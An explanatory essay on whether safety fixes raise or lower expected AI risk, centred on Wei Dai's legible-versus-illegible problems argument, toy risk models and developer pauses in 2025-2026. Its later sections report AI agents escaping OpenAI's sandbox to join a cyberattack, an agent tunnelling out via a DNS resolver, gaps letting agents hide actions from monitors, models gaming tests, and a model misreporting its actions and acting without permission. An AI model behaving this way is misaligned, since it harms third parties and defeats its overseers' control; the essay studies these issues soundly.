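# Does solving AI safety problems raise or lower expected risk?

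## What it means for a safety fix to raise or lower expected risk

AI safety research is the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control over them. Much of the work is finding ways a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can go wrong and developing remedies, or safety fixes. A fix might stop a model from deceiving its users or helping someone make a weapon. If nothing else changes, the fix makes the world safer.

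A safety fix also removes a reason to wait, so the company that builds the model may release it sooner, give it to more people, or move on to a more powerful successor earlier than planned. If that response adds more danger than the fix removed, the world is less safe even though the fix worked as intended. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and the answer affects which problems they should work on.

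### Expected risk

Expected risk is the probability of catastrophe averaged over the ways events could go, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 70% chance that developers are careful and a 30% chance that they are careless, and that the probability of catastrophe is 1% if they are careful and 10% if they are careless. Expected risk is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. A fix lowers expected risk if it reduces that figure, even if it raises the probability of catastrophe in one of the two cases.

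To show where a fix acts, it helps to use a formula from general risk analysis. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) write the risk from a given source of danger as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from any town (exposure), or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). If switching to milder chemicals reassures the owner enough to build the next plant beside a town, hazard falls but exposure rises. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by the ability to cope with an accident. That ability may be considerable for a chemical leak, but it may be zero if people lose control of a very capable AI system, so they could not count on learning from the first accident.

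### Direct and behavioural effects

The direct effect of a fix is how much it would change risk if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. The behavioural effect is the further change in risk that comes from people acting differently because of the fix. The net effect is the sum of the two.

Suppose a developer plans to deploy one system, with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a fix halves the risk of each deployment to 1%. The developer might then deploy once, as planned, or two or three times. The chance that *n* deployments all go well is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

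| Situation | Danger of each deployment | Total risk | Direct effect (percentage points) | Behavioural effect (percentage points) | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix, one deployment | 2% | 2.00% | – | – | – |
| Fix, one deployment | 1% | 1.00% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Fix, two deployments | 1% | 1.99% | −1.00 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| Fix, three deployments | 1% | 2.97% | −1.00 | +1.97 | +0.97 |

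The fix is equally effective in all three lower rows. With two deployments, the developer's response cancels almost all of the benefit, and with three, the risk is about 50% higher than before the fix.

Nobody can be sure beforehand how the developer will respond, so expected risk has to be averaged over the possible responses. Someone who gives the three responses chances of 50%, 30% and 20% should put expected risk after the fix at about 1.69%, down from 2% without it. Someone who gives them chances of 20%, 30% and 50% should put it at about 2.28%. These two people agree about the technology, but they disagree about whether the fix helps because they expect different responses from the developer.

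The size of the fix matters as well, because a large fix can still lower the overall danger even if the developer responds by deploying much more often. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Halving the danger from 2% to 1% adds only about 0.3 of a nine, and one extra deployment nearly cancels it. A fix that added a full nine would cut the danger from 2% to 0.2%, and the developer would have to make more than ten deployments to return to 2%.

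This arithmetic makes two simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them can move the total risk in opposite directions. It assumes that the deployments are independent. If all three systems share one hidden flaw, they will either all fail or all work, and the total risk stays close to 1% however many the developer deploys. It also assumes that every deployment is equally dangerous. If the fix encourages the developer to deploy a more capable successor with a 3% risk, that single extra deployment raises the total to 3.97%, nearly double the original figure.

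The behavioural effect can also be helpful. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that cheaper safety features make future designers more likely to include them, in which case other people's responses add to the benefit. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a method for inspecting and steering what goes on inside a model. Its self-assessment describes a possible harmful response, in which people worry less about models that only pretend to share human goals, and developers or countries then race harder. No measurements support this conjecture.

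A mathematical model of regulation gives some reason to think that whether a safety measure raises or lowers risk depends on its details. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a company builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists adapt it for particular uses. The company and specialists agree in advance how to share the revenue. Weak regulation backfires in this model across a wide range of settings. Suitable standards for both the company and the specialists raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation, because the standards commit each side to its part. This result does not carry over directly to technical fixes, which differ from legal standards, but it does show that a harmful response to one safety measure is poor evidence that every such measure will provoke one.

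Some fixes also make a model more capable, which makes the direct and behavioural effects harder to separate. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more honest or just more accurate, and greater accuracy is useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones. If the more accurate model is more dangerous when the same people use it for the same purposes, the extra danger is part of the direct effect. If its usefulness attracts investment and speeds up development of the next model, that is part of the behavioural effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring how a method affects general capabilities as well as safety, though such tests won't show whether a developer changes its plans.

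### From training to release

How a developer can respond to a fix depends on how it builds AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a series of stages that often overlap. The developer collects and cleans a very large body of data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards answers that people rate highly. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then combine it with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests, and deploy the finished system externally, to customers or the public, or internally,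 to their own staff. After deployment, the developer monitors and updates the system.

Safety checks can take place at several of these points. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluations during a training run, evaluations of the final model before release, and monitoring of the model in use, since some bad behaviour may appear only in situations the model never encountered in training. A model that passes a check can still be unsafe. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before deployment has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer may therefore believe it has solved a problem that its tests merely no longer detect.

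Many of the disputed fixes belong to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human interests (Filan, 2021). In Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, alignment research makes the system itself less hazardous, for example by reducing its dishonesty or tendency to seek power. They separate it from robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (noticing dangers) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the wider setting, including malicious use). Researchers can make progress in one of these areas and still fail in the others. Alignment also includes several problems, which researchers may solve at different times.

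Solving one safety problem can bring deployment forward, before other problems are solved. Suppose a developer will not release a system until someone solves problem A, which would normally take five years. Other researchers need four years to solve problem B, which the developer has not noticed, so they would finish a year before the release. If a working fix for A instead arrives after two years and the developer releases the system at once, the release comes two years before B is solved. Fixing B after release may be difficult. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, and they add that designers sometimes cannot add a safety feature late.

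The example works only if the developer is waiting for A and somebody is making progress on B in the meantime. There is some evidence that safety work can delay a company's plans. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting higher security standards in the places where it trains and tests its models had delayed its most advanced research. Such a delay falls short of a general policy of waiting until every known problem is solved.

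### How the debate developed

This worry predates the terms now used for it. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika noted the argument that safety work creates a false sense of safety and so leads to earlier deployment. They replied that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, but that the field should be on guard in the future.

The worry became a dispute about a particular technique, RLHF. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) tried to sort out what people were disagreeing about. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own work on the method against the charge that it had done more harm than good. In May 2024 Philip Trammell posted notes on risk compensation, the idea from economics that people take more risk when a safety measure makes each risky act less dangerous.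 In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) made the argument in general form, saying that fixing the problems decision-makers can see brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the ones they can't. Dai suspected that others had made the same case before, perhaps in the RLHF dispute, and described his contribution partly as generalising the idea and giving it a convenient name.

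### Cause, timing and estimation

Shlegeris complained that conversations about RLHF were muddled because they "equivocate between a bunch of different questions". Discussions of safety fixes in general can easily become muddled in the same way. It helps to ask separately what a fix causes, when it comes, and whether anyone can estimate the net result.

The effect of a fix is the difference between the world that contains it and the world that would have existed otherwise. A company that releases a model a month after a fix might have released it then anyway, in which case the release is not part of the behavioural effect. The researchers who made the fix may also be replaceable. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that if other people would have developed RLHF regardless, Christiano's work on it must have made no net difference. The reply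 was that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way.

An earlier fix may bring earlier deployment, which leaves less time to solve the remaining problems. Christiano, however, expects most effective safety work to happen once people have systems that are much closer to being dangerous, because they can't study the failures they fear in a realistic form until then. If he is right, losing a year of research early on matters less than losing one near the end. Deployment may also be the wrong date to use, because a catastrophe could begin while a developer is still testing or even training a model, as one commenter on Dai's post observed.

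It is hard to estimate how much a fix changes expected risk. Companies attempt part of the task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating, before deployment, the severity and probability of harm from several dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. But the behavioural effect of a fix also depends on rivals, investors and governments, and on systems that nobody has built yet. The comments on Christiano's post illustrate the difficulty. One participant guessed that ChatGPT, which had become enormously popular a few weeks earlier and whose success he credited mostly to RLHF, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Another found this far too high until the first explained that he was assuming total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2% to 5%. The second participant could accept that, and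 estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would probably have caused a delay of one to four weeks. The first still thought that this money would speed up the most advanced AI several times more than other investment would. They had not settled how much RLHF had contributed to the extra investment, and neither had yet converted the delay into a change in the probability of catastrophe.

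## The argument that fixing visible problems brings dangerous AI sooner

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency who has written about AI safety for many years, makes the most general case that safety work can raise expected risk. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and government policymakers can recognise and understand, from illegible ones, which they overlook or fail to grasp because the problems are obscure, hard to follow, or in a blind spot that many people share. Dai accepts that legibility comes in degrees but treats it as all or nothing to keep the argument simple.

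Dai wrote the post after hearing that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. The news made Dai feel bad, which puzzled him, because he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He decided that he had really wanted philosophers to work on problems that were still illegible.

### The steps of the argument

Dai's reasoning has four steps:

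1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible safety problem appears to them to be unsolved. This is the halt assumption.
2. If researchers solve the legible problems sooner, leaders will therefore deploy sooner.
3. Leaders may well deploy while illegible problems remain open, because they don't know that there is anything to wait for.
4. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems, and any that are still open could lead to catastrophe.

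Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. (Expected value is like expected risk, but counts good results as well as bad.) He compares such work to AI capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful, because both bring forward the date when someone deploys very powerful AI.

It takes fewer assumptions to show that solving a legible problem early has low value than to show that it has negative value. If leaders wait to deploy until the problem is solved, solving it early prevents no harm from that problem, so the value is low. For the value to be negative, the early solution must also bring deployment forward, and the lost time must matter.

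Solving a legible problem brings deployment forward only if leaders are waiting for that solution before they deploy. A company that needs three more years to build the system, or that is also waiting for a solution to a harder legible problem, won't deploy sooner because of an early fix. In those cases the fix does no harm, but it may also do little good.

### What counts as legible

When readers asked for examples, Dai could easily give some of legible problems. He wrote that most AI companies will hold back a model that says it wants to cause human extinction, or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. He suggested that for Elon Musk's xAI, the problem most likely to delay a release was probably "wokeness". Examples of illegible problems were harder to give, because a reader who can't see why something is a problem will think it is a bad example. At first, he preferred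 to keep the discussion abstract.

Five days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025). Many of the entries are philosophical, including decision theory (what it means to choose rationally), metaethics (what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone right). Dai worries that AI systems may be poor at such reasoning and that people will still rely on them for safety research or for decisions about the long-term future.

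Other entries concern how AI could affect people. AI might give some people enormous power, such as control over future space colonies, which could corrupt their values or reveal how bad they already were. AI systems might manipulate their users, on purpose or by accident. Dai also fears that much of human morality results from status competition, which has amplified some values more or less at random, with frightening results.

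The remaining entries are about strategy. One is that the risks from AI are so many and so separate that a short pause in development adds surprisingly little safety compared with a long one. Another is that advanced AI could make very large organisations so efficient that wealth and power become concentrated.

A company can test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. It's much less clear what test would reveal that a model reasons badly about ethics, or that its users' values will deteriorate over twenty years. A company that waits for good test results before deploying would therefore catch most of Dai's legible examples and few of his illegible ones. This gives some support to his claim that leaders will deploy while illegible problems are unsolved, whatever they do about legible ones.

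### A model with two problems

A small model makes it possible to see how much each step contributes. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Deployment waits for a legible problem, A. Researchers are also working on an illegible problem, B, and in any year that B is still open they have a steady chance of solving it, at a rate of 0.1 a year. The probability that B is still open after *t* years is then e^(−0.1*t*). If B is open when the system goes into use, it causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5. The risk from deploying in year *t* is therefore

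risk(*t*) = 0.5 × e^(−0.1*t*).

Suppose A would normally be solved in year 8. The probability that B is still unsolved by then is 0.449, so the risk is 22.5%. If someone solves A in year 5 and deployment follows at once, that probability is 0.607 and the risk is 30.3%. Solving A three years early raises the risk of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, even though the solution works perfectly.

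Now suppose that the developers would have deployed in year 5 whether or not anyone had solved A, and that an unsolved A carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, independent of B. Without the fix, either problem could cause a catastrophe, so the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.303), or 51.2%. With the fix, only B remains, and the risk is 30.3%.

| What developers would have done without the early fix | Risk without the fix | Risk with the fix | Change (percentage points) |
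|---|---|---|---|
| Waited until year 8, when others solve A | 22.5% | 30.3% | about +8 |
| Deployed in year 5 with A unsolved | 51.2% | 30.3% | about −21 |

Nobody knows beforehand which row applies. If *q* is the probability that the developers would have waited, the fix changes expected risk by roughly 7.9*q* − 20.9(1 − *q*) percentage points, so it does net harm only if *q* is greater than about 73%. Someone who thinks the developers would probably have waited should still want the fix if they put that probability below 73%.

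The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If an unsolved A carries a 10% risk instead of 30%, solving it removes less risk, and the fix does net harm once *q* exceeds 47%. If the developers would have waited only until year 6, the fix takes away one year of research on B instead of three, and the threshold rises to 88%.

Dai argues that problems leaders can't see are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, so few people work on them. But the more neglected these problems are, the weaker the case against solving legible ones, because extra years do little to reduce the risk from B if almost nobody is working on it. If the rate of progress on B is 0.01 a year instead of 0.1, losing three years adds only 1.4 percentage points of risk, and the threshold rises to 92%. Neglect is a better reason to get more people working on B than to avoid solving legible problems.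 If deployment comes in year 5, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut the risk from B from 47.6% to 30.3%, a reduction more than twice as large as the increase from losing three years in the original example.

### Making a problem legible

Dai recommends making illegible problems legible. If leaders came to understand B, they would wait for a solution to it too, and B would then be no more dangerous than A. He therefore thinks that getting leaders to understand an illegible problem is nearly as valuable as finding the solution. He ranks it above trying to solve the problem directly, because researchers are unlikely to solve something so obscure, and companies are unlikely to build in a solution if they don't see what it is for. Replying to a reader who praised the idea, Dai urged that philosophers spend their time explaining problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public,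 and not necessarily trying to solve them.

This advice depends on the halt assumption as much as the warning about legible problems does. In the model, if leaders who understood B were certain to wait until it was solved, the risk from B would fall to zero, though the wait could easily last another ten years. If there were only a 40% chance that they would wait, that risk would fall by only 40%, while a solution they adopted would remove all of it. Someone who doubts that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved therefore has less reason to fear solving them, and also less reason to think that explaining a problem is almost as good as solving it. Explanation would still help by attracting researchers. A commenter on Dai's post took roughly this position, agreeing that explaining problems helps in any case but doubting that it always does as much good as solving the most critical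 ones.

Dai also came to think that explaining problems one at a time might not be the best approach. In a discussion with another participant, Will Petillo, he arrived at the idea of persuading leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, so deciding on deployment by looking only at the known ones is very risky. This would avoid having to convince a chief executive that metaethics matters. But it would also give the chief executive no obvious point at which to stop waiting, since there could always be another unseen problem, and it's hard to imagine a company accepting that for long.

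If legibility determines whether leaders wait, the value of solving a problem can change while someone is working on it. Dai warned that work on an illegible problem can quickly turn from helpful to harmful if somebody makes that problem legible while others remain illegible. The model can illustrate this with a third problem, C, which is also illegible and has the same figures as B. If deployment comes in year 8, the combined risk from B and C is 39.9%. Solving B just in time cuts it to 22.5%, the risk from C alone.

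Suppose instead that leaders understand B and would wait to deploy until other researchers solved it in year 12. By then the risk from C would have fallen to 15.1%. If the first researcher solves B in year 8, deployment comes four years earlier and the risk is 22.5%. The researcher's work, its timing and the resulting risk are the same as in the previous case, so whether the work is an improvement depends on what leaders would have done without it.

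Dai concludes that people and organisations should watch for this change and be ready to switch to something else, despite habit and institutional momentum. A commenter objected that legibility usually arrives gradually, and that working on a solution to a half-understood problem is probably a good way to get others to understand it. That seems right for many technical problems, where a partial solution comes with a demonstration of what goes wrong without it. If so, the same research may both improve understanding and bring a solution closer for a long time, and it would be difficult to say when it had begun to do harm.

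Another participant in the discussion criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that had turned to public outreach, for focusing on one danger, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. If the public and policymakers oppose powerful AI only for that reason, a breakthrough in alignment would remove their objection while many illegible problems remained unsolved.

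### Suspicion of arguments against good things

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, told Dai that the post was close to his own thinking, but that he did not worry much about progress on legible problems giving people unfounded confidence. He was suspicious of arguments that nobody should make a straightforward improvement because people will respond to it badly. The usual answer, he wrote, is that "good things are good", or, in a more sophisticated version, that one should keep the improvement and deal with the bad response. He did not fully endorse either answer and allowed that Dai could still be right.

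Dai replied that the same suspicion should apply to many safety researchers' view that work on AI capabilities does harm. Wentworth argued that a capabilities researcher is building something dangerous whatever anyone else does, whereas a safety fix does harm only through other people's bad decisions. Dai did not think this difference was fundamental, because some capabilities research is theoretical and builds nothing directly, and even a finished system does harm only if people deploy it before solving enough of the safety problems or fail to secure it. Dai added that people who work on capabilities can also appeal to the idea that good things are good, since nearly everyone would eventually like AI to be both safe and highly capable.

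Dai's reply shows that one can't dismiss an argument merely because it depends on how other people will respond, but it doesn't show that safety fixes and capabilities research are equally risky. In the two-problem model, a capabilities advance that brought deployment forward from year 8 to year 5 would raise the risk by 8 percentage points, the same as the early solution to A. But if the developers were going to deploy in year 5 regardless, the solution to A would lower the risk by 21 points, and the capabilities advance would not lower it at all. Only someone who is confident that developers will wait for a solution to A should treat the two as equally risky.

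Wentworth distrusted work on legible problems for a different reason. He thought that the methods people use to make progress on them often make the illegible problems worse, and his main example was RLHF. If developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, it might learn to avoid faults that the raters notice while keeping, or even developing, faults that they miss. The danger would then grow even if nobody changed their plans, so it is part of the direct effect of the fix and doesn't depend on the halt assumption.

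Such side effects may have to be large to outweigh the benefit of a fix. Suppose developers deploy in year 5 regardless, so that solving A cuts the risk from 51.2% to 30.3%. If the method used to solve A also makes B more dangerous, the probability that an unsolved B causes a catastrophe would have to rise from 50% to about 84% before the fix did more harm than good. A smaller rise would be enough if A was never very dangerous. With a 10% risk from an unsolved A, the probability for B would have to rise from 50% to just over 61%.

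### Safety work that delays nothing

Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved before deploying, pointing to competition between companies and to releases that went ahead with known faults. How far developers actually wait is an empirical question. Dai replied that one can restate the argument so that it covers only the problems that really would hold up a deployment, and that its conclusion still follows for them.

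The restated argument is easier to defend, but it applies to fewer problems, because a problem can be visible to everyone at a company without delaying a release. One of the more detailed objections to the post gives the example of a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Carlsmith was going to do this kind of work. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or any other company would slow down because its specification was poor. If Carlsmith stayed away, the commenter argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with a worse specification, which would make an AI takeover more likely and the future less good whether or not a takeover happened.

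In the model, the probability that developers would wait for a better specification is close to zero, so the work has a benefit and almost no downside. Dai's general answer about restating the argument does not justify the original complaint about Carlsmith's job, because it leaves this sort of work outside the argument. To include it, one would have to show that a specification affects the deployment date indirectly, for example by attracting customers whose money funds faster development.

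The commenter shared Christiano's view that safety work is probably most valuable late, and added that the dangers will also be legible by then. On that view, a researcher who avoids legible problems will tend to avoid the ones easiest to make progress on. Dai had compared only equally tractable problems, and the commenter argued that in practice problems usually aren't equally tractable.

Work on a legible problem can also fail to solve it. Another commenter gave the example of jailbreaking, in which users find ways round a model's safeguards. If attackers keep breaking the defences that researchers build, the results could strengthen the case for a more cautious policy, and a company that had assumed the problem was nearly solved might wait longer. Dai's argument applies to progress that leaders find reassuring, so it doesn't cover a good deal of safety research.

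Even in its restated form, the argument can lead people to give up useful work if they misjudge what developers will wait for. One reader of the post reported that it made them care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats involving AI. Dai gives help with weapons as an example of a problem that holds up deployment, so the reader was applying the argument as he intended. But the same reader doubted that legible problems always stop a release, because software companies are used to shipping first and patching later. If companies would release a model anyway, neglecting this work would sacrifice protection without delaying the release.

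Dai was more flexible about individual cases than the original post might suggest. In the comments on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he wrote that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, and he saw some sense in expressing disapproval of people who take such jobs. He wanted exceptions for people who could explain why their work was not on legible problems or was otherwise valuable, and for those trying to make illegible problems legible to their colleagues. A commenter on the original post had suggested that Carlsmith could make such problems legible to colleagues at Anthropic.

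### Whether the hidden problems matter

If the illegible problems turn out not to matter, nothing is lost by deploying before anyone has solved them. A participant in both discussions suspected that important problems tend to be legible. In the commenter's view, the longer a problem has circulated without a clear account of how it would lead to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be "terminally illegible", meaning that it will not cause a catastrophe even if it stays unsolved. In that case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. The commenter wanted to see at least one problem that had started out obscure and later proved plainly important.

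Dai's list was partly a response to such requests, and he said that some of its entries had become more legible over time. The commenter was not convinced, because none of the entries had obviously moved from one group to the other. They saw some as legible problems that seemed compelling and the rest as very esoteric problems that could wait until after someone had built an aligned AI.

Long obscurity is some evidence that a problem is unimportant, but how much depends on why it is obscure. A participant in the first discussion listed four possible reasons: the problem affects only future systems, it is conceptually difficult, a mistaken assumption about existing systems hides it, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. A problem that affects only future systems will lack a convincing demonstration for years, however serious it is, and people may ignore an inconvenient problem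 for just as long. The commenter's inference works better for a problem that many able people have understood and examined without finding a way for it to do much harm. Few people have examined most of Dai's problems closely, so whether those problems are important remains an open question.

People might be able to solve even a serious problem later. The same sceptic argued that if developers build a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct or change it, most of the philosophical questions can wait until after deployment. Another commenter thought that many of those questions matter only once AI is far more capable than people, and that aligned systems of that kind would have to answer them anyway. Dai replied to the point about corrigibility by citing his fears about human morality. The sceptic conceded that this was a real difficulty, because somebody has to decide when and how to correct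 the AI, and public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones. Another participant remarked that corrigibility only moves the problem from the AI to whoever controls it.

If people in the model could usually deal with B after deployment, so that leaving it unsolved led to catastrophe with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, solving A early would do net harm only if the chance that developers would have waited was above about 95%. Dai's argument therefore requires that some of the problems leaders can't see are both dangerous and hard to fix after deployment.

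### Legible to whom?

One commenter called legibility "a two-place word", since a problem is always legible to somebody in particular. The commenter argued that people who already worry about AI understand enough to conclude that nobody should be building it yet, but that the general public and many powerful decision-makers do not, so persuasion is needed more than newly discovered problems. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's page for a 2026 podcast interview with Dai, described illegible problems as important issues that "aren't on almost anyone's radar". That category is narrower than the one in Dai's original post, which counts a problem as illegible if the leaders who decide on deployment don't understand it, even if every safety researcher does.

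The wider definition matters for judging ordinary technical research. A commenter used Dai's terms to interpret a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris explained how he chooses what to work on. On this reading, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies can't see yet but will probably recognise by the time they are about to deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. If he is right about the timing, the companies will want a solution when he has one ready, and nobody will have to spend years persuading them.

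People who do this kind of research and people who share Dai's concerns might therefore accept the same argument and still choose different work. They disagree mainly about what company executives and policymakers understand now and what they will have learned by the time it matters. Many technical researchers think these leaders don't yet see a good number of technical problems, but that the problems will become obvious as AI grows more capable. Dai is more pessimistic about whether leaders will ever see the philosophical problems without help.

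Leaders may also understand a problem and carry on regardless. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* wrote that he had lost faith in making decision-makers understand things they don't profit from understanding. A company leader who became worried enough to slow down would face pressure from investors, and might lose their job or fall behind competitors. Another participant replied that the heads of the main AI companies would surely accept a solution to loss of control if someone handed them one, since losing control would kill them along with everyone else.

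That reply is plausible for dangers that threaten the leaders themselves, but several problems on Dai's list do not threaten them. The concentration of power in a few companies, for example, might suit the people who run them. Dai said he was unsure how much such conflicts come from mistakes and how much from opposed interests. He thought some decision-makers might be nearly impossible to persuade, and put some hope in people who are easier to reach, such as those developing AI systems that will advise leaders. When leaders stand to gain from a problem, it would matter most to reach people who could force a company to wait, such as legislators and voters.

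## Whether AI developers hold back systems with known safety problems

In 2025 and 2026, several leading developers found serious problems in systems they were building or about to release. Their responses are the best available test of Dai's halt assumption.

A delay supports the assumption only if the developer delayed because of a known problem and went ahead once it believed the problem was solved. It also matters what the developer delayed, because stopping a training run can postpone more powerful AI, while keeping a finished model from the public may do nothing to slow work on the next one.

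OpenAI has a written rule that resembles the halt assumption. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, such as cyberattacks, until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. Senior leadership can reject the advice, though a board committee oversees these decisions. How long OpenAI waits therefore depends on what its leadership considers sufficient.

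### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of OpenAI's sandbox, a testing environment that is usually cut off from the internet. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that hundreds of the agents took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

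OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely restart. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it meant to deploy. During that time it strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring.

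OpenAI found a second reason for caution on 7 August, when it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, while it tried smaller runs and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

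OpenAI let work restart as it met the new standards, so a fix ended much of this delay. Better sandboxes built a year earlier might have shortened the pause, but they might also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The direct effect of a fix can therefore be large even when developers are waiting for it.

The repairs were incomplete. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. Kahn reports that the company would restart them only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then attacking its own system to look for others. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and it fixed the unknown flaws they found. It resumed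 training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This case fits the halt assumption better than any other from these two years. OpenAI stopped work because of a known problem. While the repair was still under way, it named a condition for restarting, and it restarted after eleven days, once it had reported that it had made the repairs.

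Together, the two pauses also resemble the later steps of Dai's argument on a small scale. OpenAI restarted work in August because its sandboxes seemed secure, but it had overlooked a gap. However, it discovered the gap by running a model. A longer pause in August would have delayed that discovery unless testers had found the gap another way, so waiting doesn't always bring a hidden problem closer to a solution.

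Reuters also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. For the halt assumption, it is enough that OpenAI's leaders believe the patches work, even if they are wrong.

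Pauses can hold up safety research too. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, but when it stopped all use of its most capable models in September, its researchers could not run experiments on them. The stop would not have held up work on metaethics, which does not need those models. A pause therefore helps more with illegible problems when the work can be done without the models that the developer has switched off.

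OpenAI made its rules stricter after these incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in fields such as aviation, as a goal. By November, OpenAI was training its most advanced models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also sets out a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These rules give the company definite points at which to wait, but don't settle how long it would wait if nobody could produce a satisfactory safety case.

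### A cancelled release

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. However, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The company told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

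The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the halt assumption than a pause after an embarrassing attack, because the company had a launch date, the problems were legible, and it gave up a more capable product. If alignment researchers had known in September how to remove the deception, the company would probably have released the model in October, which is the behavioural effect that Dai describes.

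OpenAI kept developing models after the cancellation, however. It put its effort into making future models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. It had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so an early fix would have given the public a model of roughly this kind about two months sooner at most. It is much less clear that the fix would have made the more powerful systems that worry Dai arrive sooner, since OpenAI was already working on the next ones.

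A company that checks whether a new model is worse than its predecessor may release one that is no worse but still sometimes deceives people. Such a company holds the model back only until test results on a known problem are acceptable, which may happen long before anyone solves the problem.

### Releases with safeguards or limited access

Developers can also release a model on time but limit what people can do with it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model would. It released the model with stronger protection against theft and filters designed to block help with such weapons.

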